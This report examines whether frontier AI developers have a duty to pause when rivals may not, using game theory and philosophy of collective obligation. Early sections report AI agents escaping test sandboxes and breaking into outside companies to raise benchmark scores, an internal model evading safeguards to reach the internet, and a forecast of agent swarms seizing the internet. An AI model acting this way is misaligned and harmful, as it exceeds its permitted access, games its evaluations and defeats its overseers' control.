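# Whether AI developers have a duty to pause when they cannot be sure their rivals will

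## The shared risk and the choice each developer faces

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it performs well, and each new generation takes an enormous amount of computation. During 2026 the heads of the leading developers began to argue publicly that capabilities were growing faster than the means of controlling them, and that the whole field should slow down. Several have said they would slow or pause if their rivals verifiably did the same, but they have kept building stronger models. This report asks whether any of them has a duty to stop, and whether uncertainty about its rivals excuses it from stopping. Moral philosophers had already studied problems with this structure in other settings.

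### The frontier developers in December 2026

Three American companies lead the field. In mid-November, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order is not stable. OpenAI's model overtook Google's by scoring five points higher than the model OpenAI had released in early September. All three companies released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

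Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot also train large models. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and alter them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days after closed models these open-weight models reach the same scores. On 3 December the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. If the three leaders stopped today and Moonshot kept its pace, a freely downloadable model would match their current public models in about three months. It might take longer, since followers may slow down when they have nobody ahead to learn from.

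### The danger they describe

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for alarm. The first, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for anyone to understand the results. The second was an incident at OpenAI, which disclosed in July that its AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did so to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned with human intentions, could take over the whole internet with a network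 of hijacked computers.

That forecast is one man's judgment, and he concedes that the July incident hurt nobody and cost little. He has better evidence for his claim that the problem is industry-wide. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins during 2026 by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic found its three cases only when staff reviewed 141,000 past test runs. Meta's model could reach the internet because a test was misconfigured, so careless testing was part of the problem. In a September essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued more generally that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

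This is a shared risk, one that several developers create together and that falls on everyone, whoever triggers it. One company's restraint may do little to reduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four developers independently runs a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Together they create a chance of about 18.5 per cent. If one of them stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 14.3 per cent, so the public is safer but still in danger.

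A pause would also change the pressure to cut safety spending, though it is hard to say in which direction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how a race to the bottom works. A company that spends less on safety can move faster, which raises its expected place in the race and lowers everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut too. A company that slows down might relieve some of that pressure. But the paper also cites research on continuous technology races in which a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. A pause by the leader would shrink that lead and could make the race tighter.

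Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, since beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race. Amodei partly agrees, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead also accelerates the field. So a developer that stops removes its own share of the danger and some unknown part of the pressure it puts on others. It may also hand the lead to someone less careful, and nobody has a good estimate of whether that risk outweighs the benefit.

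### What a developer can do

Public debate often uses the word "pause" for several kinds of restraint without distinguishing them. They differ in what developers stop doing and in whether the restraint depends on what rivals do.

The smallest step is for a company to withhold one training run that it could do. Anthropic came close to this in November, when it postponed the start of its next large run to January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing and that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then.

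OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns. Withholding a finished model in this way protects the public from misuse by customers, but thieves can still steal its weights, and the company can still use it to build the next model. The July break-ins happened during a test, with no customer involved. That is why Anthropic's other measures in November included limits on the internal use of one model.

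Pacing, the word that developers came to prefer in 2026, means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei says it does not mean halting training. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be. One example of pacing is a waiting period before a developer uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

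A pause goes further by temporarily stopping the training of more capable models or the research that leads to them. It is unilateral if it does not depend on what rivals do. In September, OpenAI briefly stopped training and evaluating capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the pause hurt its competitive position. A frontier developer can therefore survive a brief unilateral pause, but a year-long one would be harder to survive.

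A provisional pause is a middle option between stopping alone and waiting for everyone. A developer pauses on its own, announces how long the pause will last, and resumes if rivals have not followed by then. This limits what the developer loses if no one else stops, while giving rivals something to respond to. Anthropic's delay is different because its end depends on Anthropic's own progress, not on what anyone else does.

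In a mutual pause, several developers stop on the same terms, each because the others do. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a mechanism that would make a globally coordinated pause possible. More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies followed in July with a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei ranks a pause among governments as the hardest of the agreements he discusses, much harder than a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons.

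### Two games

Companies that all say they want a slower race may still not slow down. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple explanations. In the tables below, developers A and B each either pause or continue. The numbers rank the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first and B's second.

Prisoner's dilemma:

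| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (4 against 3) or continues (2 against 1). A therefore continues whatever it believes B will do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

Assurance game:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
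| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the order of each developer's two best outcomes is reversed, so each now prefers a mutual pause to racing ahead alone. A's best choice is to pause if B pauses, but still to continue if B continues, since pausing alone remains the worst result. Both pausing and both continuing are therefore stable outcomes. Two developers can stay deadlocked in the second indefinitely, even though each would stop if the other did.

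What could lead developers to pause depends on whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a developer needs good enough reason to believe that its rival will pause. Trust is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer certain that its rival would pause would take advantage by continuing. Pausing becomes worthwhile only if the payoffs change, for example through a law with penalties. The difference also matters morally, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma that blames its conduct on doubt about rivals is giving a false reason. It would continue even without the doubt.

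Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem broadly enough to include both games. An older definition requires that each party gain by not cooperating whatever the others do, which describes the prisoner's dilemma. They require only that each party gain by not cooperating "given what we expect others will do", which covers the assurance game too. They also name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and these closely match the tables. Four concern payoffs: a large gain from mutual restraint, a small loss from being the only one to hold back, a small gain from exploiting others' restraint, and a heavy loss if nobody holds back. The fifth, trust, concerns beliefs. If the gain from exploiting others' restraint falls below the value of a mutual pause, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

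Which of the two tables describes the developers' situation depends on how they rank continuing while their rivals pause. Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because whoever slows alone risks defeat, but pausing alone is the worst outcome in both tables. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that President Trump told a White House audience that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that there will probably be no second place. He thereby ranked continuing while rivals pause first.

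The developers' public statements are only weak evidence that they are in an assurance game. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to stop, and would gladly sign an appeal that might make them stop. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made roughly this complaint the same day when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

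Developers who believe in the danger may not have the preferences in the second table either. A company convinced that it is the most careful developer could rank "we continue, they pause" first purely for safety, even though winning alone looks less attractive if the disaster would also strike the winner. That company would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. Preferences can also differ within a larger group of developers. Three companies might prefer a mutual pause while a fourth prefers to win, and doubt about the fourth may be enough to keep the other three from pausing.

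### Duties, excuses and groups

The tables show what each developer would prefer, but what it ought to do is a separate question. Ordinary cases help to sort the possible answers. Suppose a woman has promised to drive her neighbour to hospital. If her car will not start, she has failed to fulfil her duty, but she has an excuse and is not to blame. If she stops on the way to pull a child out of a river, she does the right thing because the rescue outweighs her promise, though she still owes the neighbour an explanation and perhaps another lift. If the neighbour had told her the day before not to bother, she had no duty left to fulfil. But a driver who has known for weeks that her battery was dying has a poor excuse when it fails.

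Developers mix these replies when they defend themselves. When Amodei claims that AI can be built safely, and that a general pause is therefore undesirable, he is denying that there is a duty to pause. When he warns about China, he grants that slowing down is worth a good deal but holds that beyond a certain point something else outweighs it. "We cannot stop while the others go on" may be an excuse or a claim that stopping alone would do no good, and the two need different evidence.

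A developer may also appeal to the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. It holds that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. No single company can bring about a general pause, so none has a duty to do so. But each can stop its own training, as OpenAI did in September, and try to persuade the others, so the principle does not cancel a duty to do those things. What rivals can do jointly is also disputed. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, while Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption from competition law before it addresses safety.

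The word "can" raises a further difficulty when the subject is a group. A company can decide and act as a single agent because it has a board, a chief executive and procedures that turn many people's opinions into one decision. Rival companies have no such procedure in common, so a demand that "the industry" should pause reaches nobody who can decide for the industry. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September barely changes this. Under it, the companies meet regularly to set standards, but it is voluntary and makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Earlier that month, state lawmakers had asked for more in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), which called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

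Amodei does not think that all developers should pause, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, according to an Axios report reposted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). If a company came to agree that all developers should pause but doubted that its rivals would, it would still have to decide what it was obliged to do.

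## Whether rival developers can have a duty as a group

A company that thinks every frontier developer should pause cannot make the others do it. If anyone has a duty to bring about a general pause, the developers must have it together. This would be a collective duty, which falls on several agents because they can fulfil it only together. Each agent's part is its member duty. Philosophers disagree about whether a set of agents with no common organisation can have such a duty, and the answer affects what a single developer has to do.

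### The passengers who did nothing

The modern debate goes back to a 1970 article by the philosopher Virginia Held. *What 'We'?* (Lawford-Smith 2015) quotes a case from it in which seven strangers are sitting in a subway car. The second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor, then beats and strangles them to death within five minutes. The other five do nothing. None of them could have subdued the attacker alone, but two or more together would very probably have managed it without serious injury. Held thought we would consider the five responsible, as a random collection of people, for failing to act as a group.

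Anne Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, objects that only agents can have duties and that the five passengers are not an agent, because they have no procedure for deciding anything together. In her view, only the individual passengers failed.

Lawford-Smith makes a similar point with the example of a small lake. A hundred people drop litter into it on a hundred consecutive days, each with good reason to think that nobody else does so, and the fish die. If the hundred are responsible as a group for killing the fish, the group must have had a duty not to kill them. But she can find nothing that could have had such a duty, only a hundred people each responsible for their own litter. She also thinks that talk of group duties does practical harm, because a demand addressed to "humanity" or "the affluent" doesn't specify what any particular person should do.

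She allows two exceptions, in which "the group ought to" is shorthand for "each member ought to". The first is when success requires every member's contribution. The second is when each contribution helps a little regardless of the others, as with donations for malaria nets. The shared risk from AI might be like the second case. In the earlier example of four developers who each run an independent risk of disaster, each makes the public safer by stopping, whatever the others do, so a theory of group duties is unnecessary.

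But that example assumes that the developers who continue do not speed up or take over the work of those who stop. If the danger comes from a level of capability that somebody is going to reach, one company's pause may only change who reaches it first. A pause then works only if nearly everyone close to the frontier joins it, so Held's problem applies again.

Hans Bernhard Schmid defends a view close to Held's. He argues that even unorganised strangers can deserve collective blame if they have the right practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. The passengers presumably had this knowledge, since holding down an attacker takes little planning. Developers have less of it, because their proposals range from short waiting periods to a complete stop.

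### A duty to form a group

Stephanie Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, agrees that only agents have duties, but thinks individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Suppose strangers on a beach see a swimmer drowning. Nobody can reach the swimmer alone, but they could by forming a human chain. The strangers are not yet a group that could have a duty to form the chain. Each of them can still shout to the others and start working out who stands where, and Collins thinks each has a duty to take such steps. Once they have become a group that can decide and act, the group has a duty to rescue the swimmer, and each member it assigns a place in the chain has a duty to take it.

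*Collective Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher 2019) sets out five conditions for this duty. The outcome must be morally pressing. Either nobody already has a duty to secure it, or too many of those who do are neglecting that duty. The group that people could form would have a duty to secure the outcome. Each person must be able to take the steps without an unreasonable burden. Finally, others must not be about to succeed in forming a group with a stronger duty. Governments have more power to impose a pause, but developers can dispute the last condition on that ground only if governments are going to succeed. A developer that expects them to fail cannot cite them as a reason not to act.

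A group can be simple and still be able to act. In Lawford-Smith's version, someone sets common goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two members let the results count in their own decisions, and someone assigns the roles. Members can still weigh the group's decisions against other things they care about. The regular meetings under the White House accord partly meet these conditions, but they lack a procedure for telling any company to delay a training run. A committee might be enough, even if each company had agreed only to take its recommendations seriously. Collins later loosened the duty. In her book *Group Duties*, it is a duty to respond to one another with a view to either forming a group or producing the outcome directly, so developers could also coordinate a pause without forming a group.

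Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, had already seen a difficulty with duties to help form a group. Forming a group is itself a collective action, since nobody can do it alone. On her account, a member has a duty to do its share of a collective action only if it believes that the others will do theirs. The duty to help form a group would then depend on believing that others will help too. Any duty to prepare for that step would depend on a similar belief, and so on, until the agent does believe that the others will join in. A developer could use this argument to avoid even proposing a joint body, on the ground that its rivals would not respond.

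Three years later she largely answered the objection herself. A person can signal willingness, urge the others on or make the first move without anyone's help, even though standing in the water as the first link of a human chain is futile if nobody else comes. Signalling also takes little effort, sometimes no more than a nod, so few people can object that it is too demanding. She makes an exception for places such as forced labour camps, where a signal could get the sender shot. A developer that offers to pause may unsettle its investors, and competition law may limit what it can discuss with rivals, but these burdens are far less serious than the risk of being shot.

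Lawford-Smith concedes that everyone may signal and still get nowhere, because they cannot agree on aims, roles or a leader. She also accepts that if twenty witnesses watch someone die whom they could have saved together, she can say only that each failed to signal, persuade or go first. She will not call the death avoidable, because no agent controlled the outcome. After an AI disaster, the charge against each developer would be that it had not tried hard enough to organise the others, which many people would think too small a charge.

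### Starting from what "we" could do

Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, argues that individuals can hold a duty jointly without forming a new agent, just as two people can dance together. She can therefore say that the bystanders failed to save a life without treating them as a group agent. In her version of "ought implies can", several agents can have a joint duty only if they can jointly do what it requires. Her wording covers group agents as well as individuals, so the principle applies to companies.

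Her cases involve joint necessity, meaning that it takes at least two people to produce the outcome. In Hikers, two walkers find a third trapped under a fallen tree. They can lift it only together, and no one else is there to help. This is strict joint necessity, because the rescue needs every available helper. Commuters is based on a rescue in Perth, Australia, in August 2014, when dozens of people pushed a train sideways to free a man caught between it and the platform. This is wide joint necessity, because there were more helpers than the task needed.

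Suppose each hiker asks only what would be best given what the other does. If the other lifts, she should lift, and if not, her effort is useless. Both can then wait while the man dies, and neither has broken the conditional duty she acknowledges. The commuters are in an even worse position, because each one's push matters only if the others are exactly one person short, which is unlikely and which she can't check. If they all reason this way, the train doesn't move.

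Schwenkenbecher thinks people often reason differently, and should. They consider what they could do together as well as what each could do alone, pick the best of these options and work back to their own part. She calls this we-reasoning. A simple game called hi-lo shows how it differs from looking for the best response. Two players who know the payoffs choose A or B without hearing from each other (the numbers here are only an example):

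| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| You choose B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whether the other player chooses A or B, a player's best response is to match that choice. But the other player is trying to match her too, so looking only for best responses gives neither of them a reason to choose A. Yet almost everyone would choose A at once. The game theorist Michael Bacharach explained this choice by supposing that players ask "what should we do?" and then do their part.

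A simpler explanation is that a player with no idea what the other will do might treat both of the other's choices as equally likely, which makes A worth 5 on average and B 0.5. Schwenkenbecher replies that we-reasoning also explains cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where this calculation would not favour it. She adds, following work by Hakli, Miller and colleagues, that goodwill alone does not remove the problem, because two players who want only what is best for both still face two stable outcomes and cannot choose between them by best-response reasoning. By the same logic, a developer that cared only about public safety could still wait indefinitely for its rivals.

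But hi-lo makes pausing look easier than it is. A hi-lo player who chooses B while the other chooses A gets nothing. In the assurance game, continuing alone is a developer's second-best outcome and pausing alone is its worst. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to continue that no hi-lo player has for choosing B. Campbell and Torpman (2024), in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, summarise a related criticism by Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen, who argue that appeals to a cooperative attitude risk replacing the original case with one in which people influence each other. Even then, the attitude may not be mandatory once the sacrifices involved are realistic. Developers do influence each other, so the second objection is the more serious one for them.

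Schwenkenbecher argues that agents have a joint duty only if they are jointly capable of the task and none has an overriding duty or faces an undue burden. Each agent, if conscientious, must also have reason to believe that the joint option is morally best and to work out its own part from there. Those reasons depend on the evidence a careful agent would gather, not on what the agent happens to believe. So if that evidence supports Amodei's view that a general pause is undesirable, developers have no joint duty to pause. But a developer that avoided looking at the evidence still has the duty if the evidence supports a pause and the other conditions are met.

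She also thinks agents should supply the evidence others need. A company that hides an alarming test result may leave its rivals without the reasons that would oblige them to act.

Collins rejects the idea of a single duty that people hold jointly. She also denies that people need we-reasoning to see why they should persuade others, since those who ask only what they can best do themselves will often reach the same conclusion. The two philosophers' theories differ more than their views on whether one should persuade others.

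### How far developers resemble the hikers

In 2013 Schwenkenbecher argued that humanity cannot have a joint duty to mitigate climate change, because billions of scattered people cannot act jointly. She softened that view in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), where she gives a qualified defence of very widely shared duties. She still treats small groups as the easier case, and says that continued mutual reassurance is often the key to their success. Frontier developers are few, each can commit itself, and the heads of four of them endorsed a slower pace on the same day in September. They therefore can't easily excuse themselves by saying they lack the means to act together.

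If the aim is to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, the developers' case is closer to Hikers than to Commuters. The number of companies needed depends on the length of the pause. Moonshot is about three months behind, so the three leaders might be able to stop the frontier from advancing for a month by themselves, provided that Meta and SpaceXAI are not close enough to pass them. For a year they would need Moonshot too. A hiker who refuses to help, knowing that both hikers must lift, may be individually to blame for the death, because she cannot truthfully say, as a commuter could, that somebody else could have taken her place. Each leading developer is in much the same position as the hiker.

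The comparison fails in two other respects. Neither hiker profits if the tree stays where it is, while a developer may win customers and investors when a rival stops. The hikers also did not fell the tree. In a case from Lawford-Smith (2012) that is closer in this second respect, four furniture removers drop a piano on a child, and it takes all four to lift it. She notes that most people think duties to repair a harm one has caused are much stricter than duties to help. Kahn (2023) extends Collins's duty to significant harms that many agents produce without intending to coordinate. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to organise than the beachgoers, who only happened to be there.

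### Whether competition makes a pause impossible

Companies under commercial pressure may say that they cannot stop. Zofia Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, offers a way to check such a claim. On a common view, an action is feasible for a person who would probably succeed if she tried. A lecturer who would never dance like a chicken in front of her students is still able to do it. But some people cannot bring themselves to try, such as someone too exhausted to will herself to stay awake. Stemplowska counts an agent as merely unwilling if any conceivable incentive, even one that nobody could really offer, would lead the agent to try and probably succeed.

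Under this test, an action's difficulty affects whether it is feasible, but the burden on the person doing it does not. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult but may be little burden to the rider, while kissing a frog is easy but quite disgusting.

By this standard, a developer that says it cannot pause is usually able to pause but unwilling. If someone covered its losses and guaranteed that no rival would overtake it, it would very likely stop. OpenAI stopped briefly in September without any such guarantee, and the harm it reported to its competitive position did not make stopping impossible. Another company might refuse every offer because it sincerely thinks a pause would be wrong, perhaps on the grounds that Chinese projects would pull ahead. Stemplowska would call the pause feasible for that company too, since she does not count a moral conviction as an inability.

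A company may be able to pause even when its chief executive cannot. If she ordered a year's pause, the board might dismiss her and restart training within a week, so a lasting pause could be infeasible for her. It would still be feasible for the company, because the board could let her order stand. Angry investors would make that choice harder but not impossible, whereas a government order to keep training would be a real obstacle.

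The size of the sacrifice can still limit what a developer has to do. Schwenkenbecher, drawing on the philosopher Robert Goodin, holds that morality may demand greater sacrifices when more is at stake, but not sacrifices morally out of proportion to the stakes. She would weigh each agent's sacrifice separately, so developers could not weigh the industry's combined losses against the benefit. Each would have to show that its own loss was out of proportion to the danger averted. Losing some market share would hardly meet that standard, though the failure of an unusually careful company might, because the public would lose something too.

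Stemplowska adds that for a joint action to be feasible, each agent must be in a position to know how to perform it, or at least that its own part is needed. She borrows a case from David Estlund in which a patient needs one doctor, Slice, to operate and another, Patch, to stitch. Surgery without stitches would make his death agonising. Each doctor has good reason to believe that the other has gone golfing, and neither can contact the other. Stemplowska concludes that saving the patient is not feasible and that neither doctor has left him to die. If they had been able to communicate and coordinate, she says, failing to treat him would have counted as leaving him to die. Unlike the two doctors, AI developers can communicate and coordinate with each other.

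Rival developers would still have to agree on what pausing involves. Schwenkenbecher imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a red button. If both press, a trapped person goes free. She thinks each ought to press, even without knowing what the other will do. Stemplowska has a similar example with 1,000 numbered buttons in each room, where only a matching pair saves the life. That rescue is not feasible, even if both people are willing. A pause could also take many forms, since developers would have to settle which runs to stop, at what size and for how long. Unlike the people in the rooms, they can discuss which form to choose.

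### One developer, tomorrow morning

Suppose a frontier developer accepts all the facts above and believes a general pause would be best. On Held's view, the developer would belong to a group that deserves blame if its members do nothing, but the view does not specify what the developer's chief executive should do first.

Collins and Lawford-Smith give her more guidance. She should write to named rivals stating the terms on which her company would pause if they did, propose a procedure for settling those terms and send someone with authority to negotiate. If a rival has already made such an offer, she should answer it. Her company could keep training in the meantime. Anthropic's call in June for a mechanism to coordinate a pause was a step of this kind, although calling for a mechanism commits a company to less than offering to follow its decisions. Lawford-Smith thinks that once enough companies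 have signalled that they are willing, someone has to act first. The endorsements of 12 September do not quite bring developers to that point, because they concerned a slower pace rather than a pause.

Schwenkenbecher would require developers to send the same messages and share any evidence of danger that rivals lack, and she might require more. In her view, if developers have a joint duty to pause, each should start doing its part unless it has good reason to believe that too few others will contribute. It could start by holding off on a training run or pausing provisionally. The philosopher Sean Aas emphasizes being prepared to do one's part once sufficiently certain that others will do theirs. Schwenkenbecher admits that she has no simple rule for when to give up on acting together. A passenger who has good reason to think that nobody will help her overpower the attacker need not try it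 alone, but she should still call the police.

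## When doubt about others excuses a developer, and what readiness requires

Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of the defence that a company need not stop when its rivals might not. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), he considers two people who promise each other to do something later, with no government to enforce the agreement. Hobbes argues that any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and words alone are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. The covenant binds if a common power can compel both people to keep it, since neither then has good reason to fear that the other won't. The US government could be that power for the three leading developers, but no common power can compel both American and Chinese companies.

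For Hobbes, suspicion excuses someone from a promise only if it rests on something that happened after the promise was made, such as a sign that the other party does not intend to perform. A fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot release them later. A developer that promised to pause alongside its rivals, knowing how ambitious they were, could not cite their ambition as a reason to break the promise.

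In the same chapter Hobbes makes it a law of nature that a man "be willing, when others are so too" to give up his right to all things, as far as peace and self-defence require. Chapter 15 adds that people must always want the laws of nature to take effect but need not always act on them, since someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would only ruin himself. So Hobbes excuses people from going first, but they must still be willing to act if others do. Philosophers have since tried to work out what that willingness involves for members of a group, including those who never promised anything.

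### Two simple rules

Suppose frontier developers have a collective duty to pause. The simplest account of what this requires of each developer is that it must do its part regardless of what the others do. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, rejects this account with the example of a towing company in which the owner supplies a lot, a dispatcher takes the call and a driver hitches up the car. If the owner has supplied no lot, the driver has no reason to hitch up the car because he has nowhere to take it. Similarly, a developer's pause can be pointless if rivals are about to reach the dangerous level of capability anyway.

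The other simple rule is that each must do its part if the others do theirs. That avoids pointless sacrifices, but Goodin (2012), in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, objects that people who are all unwilling cannot excuse one another. He thinks other people's unwillingness can excuse only someone who was genuinely willing to do his part in a joint task if they did theirs. In Aas's version of the problem, nobody at the towing company cares about the job, so nobody works and nobody checks whether the others would. Under the rule, none of them has done anything wrong, although they had agreed to tow the cars. Similarly, two developers that both mean to race whatever happens could each defend themselves by truthfully pointing out that the other is not going to stop.

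### A duty to act or to have evidence

Lawford-Smith's 2012 rule avoids the pointless sacrifice and makes the excuse harder to get. In her example, four furniture removers have dropped a piano on a child, and each must lift his share unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others will not.

She chose this wording over a looser one, on which a remover must lift if he reasonably believes that the others will. He could satisfy that rule by never forming the belief, even if his three colleagues were already bending down and waiting for him to take his corner. Under her final wording he needs evidence to stay out, so stubborn doubt and ignorance no longer excuse him.

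The duty also covers the whole either-or, and not just the lifting. Compare two ways of reading the rule:

- If he reasonably believes that another will not lift, he has no duty.
- He has a duty to do one of two things: lift, or reasonably believe that another will not.

On the first reading, his belief removes the duty. On the second, which is hers, he still has the duty and fulfils it by holding a belief that the evidence supports. Aas likes this structure because something can still be demanded of a member who cannot usefully act. The word "excuse" is therefore a little loose here, since a developer that meets the rule is more like someone who has kept a promise than someone who had a good reason for breaking it.

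Lawford-Smith makes an exception to the rule for joint tasks in which each contribution does some good by itself. She thinks members must contribute to these regardless of what they expect the others to do. A developer can therefore use doubt about its rivals as an excuse only to the extent that its pause would achieve little alone.

She accepts that a group can be to blame when none of its members is. If each remover has good reason to think that another will run away, the company has failed the child but no remover has failed in his member duty. She also considers members who conspire not to help so that each has excellent evidence that the others won't. She blames them for conspiring but not for declining to make an effort that had become futile. That seems right for conspirators, but rivals who all know that nobody cares have the same evidence, and they have made no agreement for which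 they could be blamed.

### Caligula's bodyguard

Aas thinks Lawford-Smith's rule is too strict about what members believe and too lenient about what they are willing to do. He argues this with two versions of a story about the Roman emperor Caligula. Only the emperor's guards can remove him, and only by killing him together. Surveillance prevents them from planning it, and a guard whose attempt failed would suffer horribly.

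In one version, each guard thinks his fellows are decent Romans who might well join him if he struck first. He cannot be confident that they would, so he need not take the risk, but he also cannot reasonably believe that they would hold back. A guard who does nothing therefore breaks Lawford-Smith's rule, because he lacks the belief that would justify not acting. Aas thinks this guard has done nothing wrong, even though the bodyguard as a whole ought to remove Caligula.

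Developers are often in the guard's position. When the head of a rival company has publicly endorsed slowing down, it is hard to be sure either that the rival would pause or that it would refuse. Under Lawford-Smith's rule, a developer with this doubt would have to pause at once. The obvious fix is to weaken the rule's belief condition, so that a member may decline to act if he merely lacks good reason to be confident that the others will join in.

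The other version of the story shows why this repair is not enough. Each guard again has good reason to think his fellows decent, but this time many of them are not, and they would falter if an attempt began. No guard can be sure of the others, so they all have the same doubt and none of them acts. Aas holds that the guards who were ready to act have done everything required of them, but that those who would have faltered have not, because they would not have helped even without their doubts.

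Aas therefore adds a condition about motivation. A member who does not act is excused only if they are unsure that enough others will act, and are prepared to act once they are sure enough. How sure they must be depends on what would happen to someone who acted alone. The table applies both rules to a developer that keeps training.

| The developer's state of mind | Lawford-Smith's rule | Aas's rule |
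|---|---|---|
| Sure that enough rivals will pause | broken | broken |
| Unsure, but would pause if it became sure | broken | kept |
| Unsure, and would keep training even if it became sure | broken | broken |
| Reasonably believes that rivals will not pause, but would pause if it became sure of them | kept | kept |
| Reasonably believes that rivals will not pause, and would keep training anyway | kept | broken |

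The last row describes a company that is in a prisoner's dilemma and blames its rivals. Under Aas's rule, the company is at fault even if its belief about those rivals is accurate.

### The two formulas

Aas writes his rule in symbols. O means that a member has a duty to make what follows true. PART means doing one's part. UNCERTAIN means being reasonably unsure that enough others will do theirs. PREP(condition, action) means being prepared to perform the action if the condition holds. What he calls the Complex Obligation is then:

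O[PART or (UNCERTAIN and PREP(not UNCERTAIN, PART))]

He argues that this comes to much the same thing as a shorter formula, the Simple Obligation:

O[PREP(not UNCERTAIN, PART)]

Every member must have conditional readiness, which here means being prepared to do its part if it becomes sure enough that the others will do theirs.

To see why the shorter formula is enough, suppose a developer is ready in this sense but breaks the longer rule. It must be training, since pausing would satisfy the rule, and it must be sure that its rivals will pause, since being ready while unsure would also satisfy the rule. So it is prepared to pause once sure, and it is sure, but it is not pausing. That is possible only if something prevents it from pausing, and Aas thinks a duty to be ready to do something would be pointless if one could not do it when the time came.

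The reverse does not quite hold, because a member can do its part without being ready. Aas imagines a tow-truck driver on strike who hands his keys to a substitute only to avoid being fired. The car gets towed, and the driver has done his part without being willing to help. Similarly, a developer whose training stopped because its chips were late would be doing what a pause requires, but would start again when they arrived. Aas sets such cases aside because they could only add to the number of groups that can have duties, and his aim is to show that many can. They matter more to outsiders judging developers, who may mistake a delay for readiness.

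### What readiness includes

Readiness does not guarantee success. Aas compares it to a soldier's duty to be prepared to fire if ordered. If the soldier's gun is going to jam and he cannot prevent it, he can still be prepared in the sense that matters, because he would fire if he could. But he could hardly claim to be prepared if he had known about the fault and left it alone. A developer that is willing to pause, but signs contracts that would bankrupt it if it did, can hardly claim to be ready either, because it created the obstacle itself.

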